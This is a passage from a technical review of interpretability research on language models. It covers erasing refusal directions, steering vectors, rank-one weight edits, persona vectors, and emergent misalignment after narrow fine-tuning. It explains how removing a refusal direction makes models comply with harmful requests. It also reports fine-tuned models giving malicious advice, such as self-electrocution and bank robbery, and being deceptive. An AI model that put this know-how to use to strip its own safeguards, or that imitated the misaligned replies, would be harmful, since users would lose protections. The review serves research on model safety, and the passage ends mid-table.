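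Another check is how well the model predicts ordinary text. In Llama-3 8B, erasing the direction raised the average prediction error on a large collection of text from 2.348 to 2.362. Subtracting the vector r from every activation at one layer stopped refusals just as well but raised the error to 2.469. Arditi and colleagues explain that erasure barely moves an activation that has little of the direction, whereas subtraction moves every activation by the same amount and pushes those from harmless prompts out of their usual range. CKA would not detect this more damaging edit at the edited layer, where it would be exactly 1, as for any constant shift.

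These tests are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they consist mostly of inputs on which the refusal direction hardly appears. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on open-ended and multiple-choice versions of questions about hazardous topics. The models refused many of the open-ended versions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. Removing the refusal direction during multiple-choice questions left the probabilities of the answer letters essentially unchanged. One would therefore expect a stable MMLU score whether or not the edit had side effects in open conversation.

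Erasing a refusal direction reduces performance more in models that write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four such models. Erasure made all four comply more often with harmful requests, but the effect was less reliable than in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30 percent of their original value.

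One reason may be that refusal can be determined at any point in these models' reasoning. The researchers found that whether a model refused varied much less across final replies sampled from the same chain of reasoning than across replies that followed different chains. The finding that refusal can be removed without changing much else therefore holds best for chat models that answer without reasoning first.

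### How large the direction is

A direction can control refusal while making up little of an activation. Epifantsev and colleagues measured the cosine between activations and the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B. At the layer where the direction was strongest, the cosine averaged about 0.34 for a reference set of harmful prompts and 0.03 for benign ones. Squaring a cosine gives the direction's share of the activation's squared length, so these averages correspond to about 12 percent and 0.1 percent.

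For open-ended hazardous questions that the model refused in most attempts, the cosine was only 0.11 to 0.12, or a little over 1 percent of the squared length. The multiple-choice versions of the same questions had cosines below 0.04. The pattern was much weaker and noisier in the other model, Qwen3-8B.

CKA depends on variance, which is different from squared length. Arditi and colleagues did not compute CKA between the original and edited models. The expectation that it would stay high is based on the algebra for erasing a direction, where the result depends on the direction's variance over the chosen prompts. That algebra covers an edit at only one layer, but they erased the direction at every layer.

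CKA would probably detect the edit with some prompts. In *Skin-Deep*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) recorded activations for 500 harmful requests and 500 benign instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the first principal component of these activations reduced refusal more clearly than removing the difference-in-means direction did. The more effective direction was therefore the one with the most variance, and erasing it lowers CKA more than erasing any other component.

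They also searched for directions along which a chat model's activations vary much more than its base model's do. In four models, the average projections of harmful and benign prompts onto the leading such direction were about three standard deviations apart. When half the prompts are harmful, a gap that wide accounts for roughly two-thirds of the variance along the direction. A comparison using only everyday prompts would not include this variance and could miss the edit.

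### One direction or several

More than one direction may stop refusal when removed. Wollschläger and colleagues searched directly for others that met two criteria. Adding more of the direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and erasing it had to stop refusals of harmful requests without changing replies to harmless ones.

They then extended the search from single directions to whole regions. Take N perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N and form every combination

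λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no coefficient λ is negative and at least one is positive. These combinations form a cone. With N = 2, it is the quarter of a plane that lies between two perpendicular arrows. Negative coefficients are excluded because subtracting a refusal direction makes refusal less likely. The researchers trained the b's so that any direction in the cone would have both properties, and tested 256 directions sampled from each cone.

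Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Five is not a sharp limit, since the worst of the sampled directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and did so sooner in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the gains from using several directions leveled off at four dimensions. The researchers say that regions outside their cones may also control refusal.

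Five perpendicular directions are not necessarily five separate mechanisms. When the researchers erased one refusal direction, a perpendicular one also weakened in later layers, because those layers process activations nonlinearly. They therefore looked for directions that pass a stricter test, in which erasing either one leaves the other's strength unchanged at every layer.

Several directions passed this test. Erasing any of them stopped refusal more often than erasing a random direction did, though directions found later in the search were less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of them together stopped refusal more often, and erasing four worked at least as well as erasing the difference-in-means direction. This is good evidence that refusal depends on more than one mechanism. But the researchers trained all the directions toward the same target replies, so they may have missed mechanisms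 that differ more.

The most effective direction also varies between models. Lee and colleagues erased several candidate directions from six models, one at a time and at a single layer. Erasing at least one of the candidates clearly reduced refusal in four models, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. The difference-in-means direction worked best in Qwen and SOLAR, and every candidate worked in one version of Mistral. The other two models may have shown no clear drop because erasing a direction at one layer is a milder intervention than erasing it at all layers.

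### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six kinds concern safety, content policy or professional advice. Two concern requests for things a model cannot do, such as those that treat it as a person with a body. Two concern incomplete or unanswerable requests, and the last is the mistaken refusal of harmless prompts.

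In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, far higher than between random directions, though some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions are therefore distinct but related. Those for safety refusals are more similar to one another than to the rest.

When the researchers used these directions for steering, the differences mostly disappeared. They tested each direction on 200 prompts, chosen so that the unaltered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. At high strength, every direction made Gemma refuse more than 90 percent of both. At lower strengths, the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones. One exception was in Qwen, where the direction for incomplete requests left both refusal rates near their initial 50 percent.

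The directions did affect how a model refused. Directions from requests that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it is not human. The direction for incomplete requests led it to express confusion briefly, and directions from safety prompts led it to mention harm and illegality.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for an explanation. These are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction. They found a small core of features common to many kinds of refusal, and many other features specific to one or a few kinds. Steering along any of the 11 directions would strengthen the core, which determines whether the model refuses, while the specific features affect the wording.

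Erasure separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. After the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the non-safety requests. Erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds worked much more broadly, reversing 87 percent of refusals in Qwen, 70 percent in Llama and 81 percent in Gemma.

On the same pooled test, erasing the main safety direction reversed only 2 percent of refusals in Gemma. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that removing this direction suppresses safety refusals, or with the earlier results on single directions. The mixed direction succeeded and is still one direction, so a rank-one change to each matrix can largely eliminate even refusals with several distinct components.

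### Why several directions are still few

The residual stream has 1,536 dimensions in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model that Wollschläger and colleagues used, and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter one. Five dimensions are 0.3 percent of the smaller space and 0.1 percent of the larger. Erasing all five would make a change of rank at most five to each matrix that writes to the residual stream. In the 42-component layer used earlier, erasing one component of variance 1 would leave CKA at 0.9998, and erasing five would leave it at 0.9988.

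The corrections affect how we interpret a change more than they affect its rank. A derivative model may refuse less because of a change along a different direction from the one a researcher computed in the base model, so checking only that direction could miss the loss. The overall refusal rate can also mislead, because a derivative that has lost its safety refusals may still refuse requests that are incomplete or beyond its abilities.

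How few directions refusal depends on is partly a result of how developers train the model. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trained models on longer refusals and then erased their refusal directions. In ordinary models, erasure moved the average activations for harmful and benign prompts much closer together. In the retrained models, this shift was only a quarter to a half as large, and the models largely kept refusing.

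### Recognizing harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for what it does, and noted that it might represent something else, such as harm or danger. The distinction matters when judging whether a derivative model has kept its base model's values, because a model that no longer refuses might have stopped recognizing harmful requests, or might recognize them and comply anyway.

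Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that models represent these two concepts separately. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the template, just before the reply. To tell harmfulness from refusal, they used harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

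At the end of the instruction, the model's representations of harmful requests it accepted lay closer to those of other harmful requests, but by the end of the template they lay closer to those of other accepted requests. Likewise, harmless requests that the model refused lay closer to other harmless requests at the end of the instruction and to other refused requests at the end of the template. Removing the template tokens lowered the refusal rate for harmful instructions from 96 to 59 percent in Llama 3 and from 100 to 85 percent in Llama 2.

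Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between them was about 0.1. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone were not enough to tell whether the two directions do different things.

To separate them, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the model now judged the request harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

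The test shows that the two directions have different effects, but it is less clear that the refusal direction doesn't change a model's judgment of harm. Refusals are negative replies, so adding the refusal direction may simply make "No" more likely. If it also made a request seem more harmful to the model, the bias toward "No" could hide that change.

More recent work on other models supports the separation between harm and refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model and found nearly the same harm direction in English and several Indic languages. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was almost perpendicular to this harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. That change was small in the early layers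 and grew nearly fortyfold between layers 4 and 18, whereas harm was most visible in the middle layers.

Training can also remove refusal while leaving recognition of harm in place. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept harmful requests outside those examples, but a measure based on activations at the end of the instruction indicated that they still recognized those requests as harmful almost as strongly as before. Comparing activations at that token could therefore show little difference between the original and fine-tuned models, which would be accurate about recognition, even though the fine-tuned model now complied with requests the original refused.

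Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from each of four chat models and compared it with activations in both the chat model and its base model. In both, the activations had high cosine similarity with the direction on harmful prompts and low similarity on harmless ones. They concluded that safety training uses a direction already present after pretraining. They also describe base models as not refusing harmful requests, though Joad and colleagues cite later work that found substantial refusal in base models too. Either way, a direction can be active on the same prompts in two models that refuse at different rates.

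## Adding a vector and editing weights by rank one

Researchers can also add a direction to a model's activations instead of erasing one, either by adding a steering vector while the model runs or by making a rank-one change to a weight matrix. A steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount. A rank-one edit also shifts activations along a single line, but the size of the shift depends on the input and may be close to zero for many inputs. Both methods can change traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, though often with side effects.

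### Two kinds of change at one layer

Steering replaces an activation x with x + αs, where s is the steering vector and α sets its strength. The two-number model refuses whenever the activation's projection onto (−0.6, 0.8) is positive, so adding 2 units along that direction makes it refuse all four inputs.

A rank-one edit replaces a weight matrix W with W + uvᵀ. For an input x, this adds (vᵀx)u to the output, where vᵀx measures how strongly x matches v.

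Suppose we want the two-number model to stop refusing (7.4, 6.8) without changing how it treats (8.6, 5.2). We can set u = (1.2, −1.6), which lowers the projection onto (−0.6, 0.8) by 2, and v = (−0.26, 0.43). The match is then −1.924 + 2.924 = 1 for the first input and −2.236 + 2.236 = 0 for the second. If the layer otherwise leaves activations alone, the projections that control refusal change as follows:

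| Activation | Original projection | After steering | Match with v | After rank-one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7.4, 6.8) | 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| (8.6, 5.2) | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| (−7.4, −6.8) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (−8.6, −5.2) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The edit works on the first input and leaves the second and fourth unchanged. But it also makes the model refuse the third, because a linear match always has opposite signs for opposite inputs. CKA between the original and edited activations is 0.99995, compared with exactly 1 for the constant shift.

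This v comes from a formula for rank-one fact editing, the method that moved the Space Needle to Paris. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, later applied it to personality. Let k be the input that the edit should respond to, and let C be the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs, which records how much they vary along each direction. Then

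v = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

and u is the desired output for k minus the current output, Wk. The match with k is exactly 1, so the edited matrix gives the desired output for k.

Multiplying by C⁻¹ divides each principal component of k by its variance, which makes the edit selective. The first two activations in the table have projections (10, 1) and (10, −1) onto the principal components. Without C⁻¹, an edit aimed at the first would affect the second 99/101, or 98%, as strongly. Dividing by the variances, 100 and 1, turns (10, 1) into (0.1, 1), whose dot products with the two activations are 2 and 0. The edit can separate the two inputs only by using the low-variance direction, to which CKA gives almost no weight.

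A rank-one edit doesn't have to be selective. If all inputs share a large common component and v points along it, every input has about the same dot product with v, so the edit acts much like a steering vector.

### How the change spreads

Later layers can turn a constant shift into one that depends on the input. Suppose the layer after the steered one rescales every activation to length 10. In terms of the principal components, steering moved the first activation from (10, 1) to (10, 3) and the second from (10, −1) to (10, 1). After rescaling, steering moves the first from (9.95, 1.00) to (9.58, 2.87) and the second from (9.95, −1.00) to (9.95, 1.00). It now lowers the first activation's first coordinate by 0.37 and leaves the second activation's unchanged, although the steering vector has no component in that direction. CKA between the steered and unsteered activations falls from 1 before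 rescaling to 0.9996 after it.

The MLP can make a larger difference. Ignoring the rescaling, suppose one of its units outputs the amount by which the projection onto (−0.6, 0.8) exceeds 2, and zero otherwise. Before steering, the unit outputs 0 for all four inputs. Afterwards the projections are 3, 1, 1 and 3, so it outputs 1, 0, 0 and 1. If the model writes this output along a new direction, the first and fourth activations now differ from the other two in a way they did not before.

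Attention carries changes between tokens by taking a weighted average of information from the current and earlier tokens. Because the weights add up to 1, an extra vector that all those tokens share also appears in the average. But the model computes the weights from the activations, so the extra vector can also change which tokens it draws on. If a rank-one edit responds to a single word, later tokens pick up the change to the extent that they draw information from that word, so the edit can still affect much of a reply.

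Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, measured how the effect of a steering vector changes direction as it passes through a model. They used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, added one vector at a single layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and recorded the resulting change in each token's activation at every later layer. At the next layer, the changes in individual tokens had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the mean change, whichever layer they steered. This similarity then fell gradually but stayed above 0.3, and rose again toward the output.

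If a change has a cosine of 0.3 with the mean direction, 9 percent of its squared length lies along that direction. Most of the change therefore differs from token to token, so centering would not remove it. The changes also became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained separately at later layers, so an early steering vector does not simply turn into a later one.

These cosines don't measure the size of the changes relative to the spread of the activations, which similarity scores depend on. No one appears to have published measurements of CKA or Procrustes distance between the steered and unsteered layers of a language model, so how much steering changes either measure in later layers is unknown.

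But effective steering vectors can be very large. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built vectors for two tasks, putting verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish. They compared each vector's length with the size of the change that occurs naturally when a prompt contains correct examples of the task instead of shuffled ones. The effective vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The vectors had little effect when scaled down to the natural size.

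The same researchers found that a much lower-rank change can work when it targets something the model already uses. They trained a model to write down each intermediate state of a puzzle, then altered its internal record of the current state without changing the text. After an edit along 16 directions, the model's next step followed from the altered state 80 percent of the time in one puzzle and 91 percent in another, compared with about 2 percent for random edits of the same rank. Out of 3,584 directions, one was enough for the full effect in the first puzzle and two in the second.

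### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. Lambert (2026) describes the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A language model is given a short description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and writes pairs of system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. The model under study then answers questions under both prompts. Researchers average its activations over the tokens of each reply and compute the difference between the means of the two sets of replies. They repeat this at several layers and keep the vector that steers most strongly.

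Adding the vector as the model generates each token strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. In Lambert's illustration of a vector for "evil", a model steered at strength 0.5 gives slightly less ethical advice but remains mostly helpful. At 1.5 it suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm.

Researchers can also use a persona vector to predict how strongly a trait will appear in a reply before the model writes it, by projecting the last prompt token's activation onto the vector. They can also project training examples onto the vector to flag those likely to shift a model's character.

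Such projections can miss differences in training data that affect behavior. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 facts. For each fact, one dataset came from a model told to assert the false claim, and another came from a model given a coherent story in which the claim was true. The first dataset led to more harmful behavior on unrelated questions for 11 of the 12 facts. Yet both datasets had similar projections onto all eight persona vectors the researchers tried. The projections showed that the data was false, but not which dataset would lead to more harmful behavior.

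Lambert also reports that Feng and colleagues built ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions. For nine of them, the measured trait changed almost linearly with steering strength, with an R² above 0.94. Adding the vectors for "inventive" and "outgoing" together raised both openness and extraversion.

Lu and colleagues compared vectors for more than 275 characters, such as engineers, bards and tricksters. The largest source of variation was how closely a character resembled the model's default assistant. Their intervention changes an activation only when its projection onto this assistant direction is below a threshold τ, adding just enough of the direction to raise the projection to τ. Setting τ at the 25th percentile of recorded projections worked best, so about three-quarters of similar activations would pass through unchanged. In a simulated conversation with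 a distressed user, the unaltered model drifted into encouraging the user to leave the world behind, while the model with the intervention warned against isolation.

Some behaviors are easier to steer than others. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B and had another model score how well the replies showed each one, out of 100. For personality traits, steering averaged 90.8 and asking for the trait in the prompt averaged 87.9. For a group of undesirable behaviors that included deception and sycophancy, steering averaged 71.3 and prompting 69.4. But for imitating public figures, steering averaged 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but is poor at supplying specific knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life.

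### Vectors found by training

Researchers can also get a steering vector by training it instead of subtracting two averages. They freeze the model's weights and adjust only the vector's entries until the model assigns a high probability to chosen text. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) did this with a single training example. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) report that vectors that steered a model toward writing vulnerable code also produced harmful answers to unrelated questions. So a vector trained on one piece of text can affect much more than the model's response to that text.

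Cao and colleagues got a similar effect without optimizing the vector directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code and averaged the differences between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same prompts. Adding these average differences to the original model's activations made it give coherent harmful replies in all 16 categories of request they tested.

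Trained vectors can also fail on inputs unlike their training data. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a vector of 2,048 numbers to help a model predict the outputs of a random neural network. The vector worked about as well on new inputs of the same kind as on those used to tune its settings, but failed on perturbed inputs.

Training only constant vectors can improve a model almost as much as fine-tuning all its weights. Sinii and colleagues trained one vector per layer in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and reached an average accuracy of 42.9 percent on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.8 percent after full fine-tuning. The original model scored 14.3 percent with the same random sampling of tokens and 24.8 percent when it always chose the most likely token.

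Some of this gain came from the first word of the reply. A vector trained at the last layer mainly made the model more likely to begin with "To". Starting the reply with that word for the model raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's benefit.

Vectors often keep some of their effect in related models. Vectors trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B improved the instruction-tuned version 74 percent as much as its own vectors did. Transfer was less reliable in Qwen2.5-7B, where vectors from the mathematics version made the instruction-tuned version worse.

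A trait direction can also still work after fine-tuning changes the model's behavior. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector from the original model reduced the misaligned answers and raised honesty above its original level.

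### Rank-one edits to traits

Hwang and colleagues treated a model's statements about itself as facts to edit. In one prompt, they asked the model whether emotions or factual arguments persuade it more. For this prompt, the input k comes from the model's representation of the word "I", and the desired output makes the answer "factual" more likely. They used 12 such prompts for each trait from the Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire. Since each prompt adds a rank-one term, the total change to the edited matrix has rank at most 12.

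They then tested the edited models on ordinary conversations about emotional experiences. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the share of replies expressing the "thinking" trait, which favors logic over empathy, rose from 36.5 to 62.0 percent. Fine-tuning on roughly 10,000 to 23,000 examples gave 61.0 percent. In Mistral-7B, the edits raised the share only from 38.1 to 44.4 percent. Most edits to the smaller model hardly affected the quality of its replies, but one for spontaneity lowered naturalness from 4.08 to 3.64 out of 5.

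Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, turned difference-in-means steering vectors directly into weight edits. They set u to the steering direction. To build v, they broke the weight matrix into its singular values σᵢ and the corresponding perpendicular input directions vᵢ, and added up the terms σᵢvᵢ. They flipped the sign of any term whose direction had a negative projection in the average input, μ. The match with μ is therefore

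σ₁|v₁ᵀμ| + σ₂|v₂ᵀμ| + …

which is positive unless every projection is zero. An average input thus always moves toward the trait, whereas a fact edit aims to leave most inputs alone. Before scaling, the edit has the same Frobenius norm as the original matrix, so a strength of 0.1 gives a change a tenth that size.

They compared this edit with ordinary steering and with a task vector, which is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100, and for each method they chose the strongest setting that kept the replies reasonably coherent:

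| Model and trait | Unedited | Steering | Rank-one edits | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, evil | 0.0 | 14.1 | 63.3 | 95.6 |
| Llama 3.1, hallucination | 17.0 | 61.5 | 98.6 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3.1, sycophancy | 3.6 | 63.9 | 94.6 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, evil | 0.0 | 8.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, hallucination | 11.5 | 89.0 | 99.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, sycophancy | 4.4 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 60.1 |

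The rank-one edits beat steering in five of the six cases. In Llama, they changed MMLU scores by at most 0.15 points and lowered GSM8K scores by at most 3.7. Reversing the edits suppressed traits. When a prompt told Llama to be evil, its score for that trait was 95.4 without an edit, 58.7 with steering and 0.5 with the reversed edits. The advantage over steering remained when Perin and colleagues applied both methods at the same layer across a range of strengths. They credit the advantage to changing the weights. One possible reason is that the edit's size varies with the input, while the steering vector's doesn't.

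The effects were smaller on tests that did not resemble the prompts used to build the edits. On a test of moral judgment, Llama scored 50.1 before editing, 45.7 after the edit that strengthened "evil", and 55.5 after the reverse edit. Still, 11 of 12 scores on such tests moved in the expected direction.

Some edits also weakened traits they did not target. Suppressing hallucination in Qwen lowered the "evil" score from 69.9 to 0.02 and sycophancy from 64.7 to 6.6. In Llama, the hallucination edit also weakened the other two traits, but the "evil" edit barely changed hallucination, which fell from 97.5 to 93.8. A rank-one edit can therefore affect several traits, and suppressing one trait can weaken another even if suppressing the second has little effect on the first.

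### Limits of control

Increasing the steering strength can eventually weaken a trait. Bas and Novak found that most traits peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell steadily. Cao and colleagues found that harmful replies became more common as strength increased, then less common as the output broke down. The nearly linear results for the Big Five may hold only within a limited range of strengths.

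Steering can severely reduce the quality of replies. Across all of Bas and Novak's trials, steered replies averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompting. Many steered models expressed the trait but ignored the question.

An average can also hide failures on individual prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reviews evidence that the same vector can strengthen a behavior on some prompts, do nothing on others and weaken it on the rest. Across 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B, Braun found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences in activations between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups' activations were well separated along the steering vector.

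Bas and Novak, by contrast, found essentially no correlation between the size of the gap between the two groups and steering success. The results may be compatible, since a large gap does not separate the groups well if the activations within each group also vary widely.

Steering vectors can point in similar directions and still have no effect on behavior. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) used different datasets to derive vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what actually influenced its answer. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another, but steering with them did not change the behavior.

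The inputs that activate a direction can also be a poor guide to how steering along it changes the output. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) describes a feature associated with text such as "January", but steering along its direction made the model write the digits of years.

Adding even a random vector can change a model's behavior if the vector is long enough. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) tested this in GPT-2-XL. A random vector as long as an ordinary steering vector for anger had no obvious effect on the text, but one ten times as long noticeably changed it. More recent work summarized by Cao and colleagues found that random vectors can make models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

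*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) measured the effect of a random direction on how often a model's stories contained events labeled "social". At the two highest strengths, the random direction lowered the rate by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. The intended direction had a much larger effect. At the lower of those two strengths, it moved the rate to 23.7 points above the random result or 17.8 points below it, depending on its sign.

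*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions partly succeeded in steering some tasks. Steering with them toward one task also lowered average accuracy across 11 tasks by 8 to 33 points.

By contrast, *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector, found little or no effect from random planes in five of six models. This may be partly because a rotation changes only the part of an activation that lies in the plane. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, a random plane contains on average less than 0.06 percent of an activation's squared length, whereas an added vector can be any length. A fair test of a steering vector therefore compares it with several random vectors of the same length.

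## Narrow fine-tuning that changes conduct broadly

Fine-tuning can change a model's character in ways nobody chose, unlike steering or weight editing, which target a trait picked in advance. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Researchers have since found single directions that can switch the behavior on, and rank-one adapters that cause it. But fine-tuning usually changes much more than the direction that controls the behavior, and some of the early findings depend on details of the data and the tests.

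### From flawed code to harmful advice

Betley and colleagues' training set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that had an undisclosed vulnerability. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that after this training, about 20 percent of GPT-4o's answers and 50 percent of the newer GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount examples in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, including GPT-4o telling users to electrocute themselves and suggesting violence as a way to make quick money.

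*Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that two comparison models did not show the effect, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code presented as educational material. Flawed code was therefore not enough by itself, and it also mattered that the model was giving the code to people who had not asked for flaws.

In the usual test, a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment with human values and on coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

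In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each field, it also wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on one kind of answer from one field and tested each copy on 44 prompts, such as "hey I feel bored". They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts, so merely wishing for more power did not count.

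Every set of wrong answers led to broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. That may be partly because copies trained on obviously wrong answers more often gave absurd replies, which the graders classed as incoherent.

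To test whether fine-tuning causes broad misalignment by wearing away safety training, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request. Fine-tuning on wrong advice made this model broadly misaligned to a similar degree, even though it had no safety training to lose.

Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it replies. The model wrote its own answers, and a grader rewarded the inaccurate ones. A reward is a single number and carries far less information about what to imitate than thousands of written examples do, yet misalignment emerged again, and more strongly in a helpful-only version of o3-mini. They suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify because the model already represents it. Some of the retrained models described themselves in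 their reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona.

### Comparing features before and after training

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer to find out what fine-tuning had changed inside the model. They used text from GPT-4o's pretraining data because they hypothesized that the representations that shape generalization form during pretraining. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features, each with its own direction.

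They ran the 44 test prompts through the models before and after fine-tuning and computed how much each feature's average activation had risen. They averaged this rise over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features with the largest average rise, about 0.05 percent of the total.

A rise in activation shows only that a feature changed along with the behavior, so the researchers next added each candidate's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations at every token. For the features that produced the most misalignment, they adjusted the strength so that no more than 10 percent of answers were incoherent. This left ten features. Subtracting the same directions from the misaligned models' activations reduced their misalignment.

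Each feature's number is its rank by increase in activation. The feature with the strongest control over misalignment, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", is number 10. None of the nine features that rose more made the final list, but the feature ranked 573rd did. The size of the increase was therefore useful for narrowing down the candidates but a poor predictor of a feature's effect on misalignment.

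In ordinary text, the toxic persona feature is most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. It also activates on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to play a role. Steering GPT-4o with this feature made it answer like a comically evil character. The change in the feature's average activation separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones.

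Most of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or fiction, and they affect behavior in different ways. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas a satire feature increased factual errors too. No single feature produced the same mix of bad behaviors as any fine-tuned model. One direction can therefore make a model misaligned without reproducing the particular misalignment that fine-tuning caused.

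The toxic persona feature could also change before behavior did. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in varying proportions. Misalignment appeared in their tests only when about 25 percent of the health advice, or 75 percent of the code, was incorrect, but the feature's activation had already risen substantially at 5 percent. The activation also rose in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on programming tests, which scored zero for misalignment on the 44 prompts but was more deceptive on other tests.

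### Steering with one feature in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search in four open models. They fine-tuned each on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, then compared the result with a copy fine-tuned on good answers in the same field, rather than with the original model. This comparison canceled out changes that any training on medical text, for example, would cause.

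They then picked 126 features whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, about 30 per model, and steered with them one at a time. Twenty-five of these features induced misalignment. The highest rates, as percentages of 240 answers to eight open-ended questions, were:

| Model | Steering with one feature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
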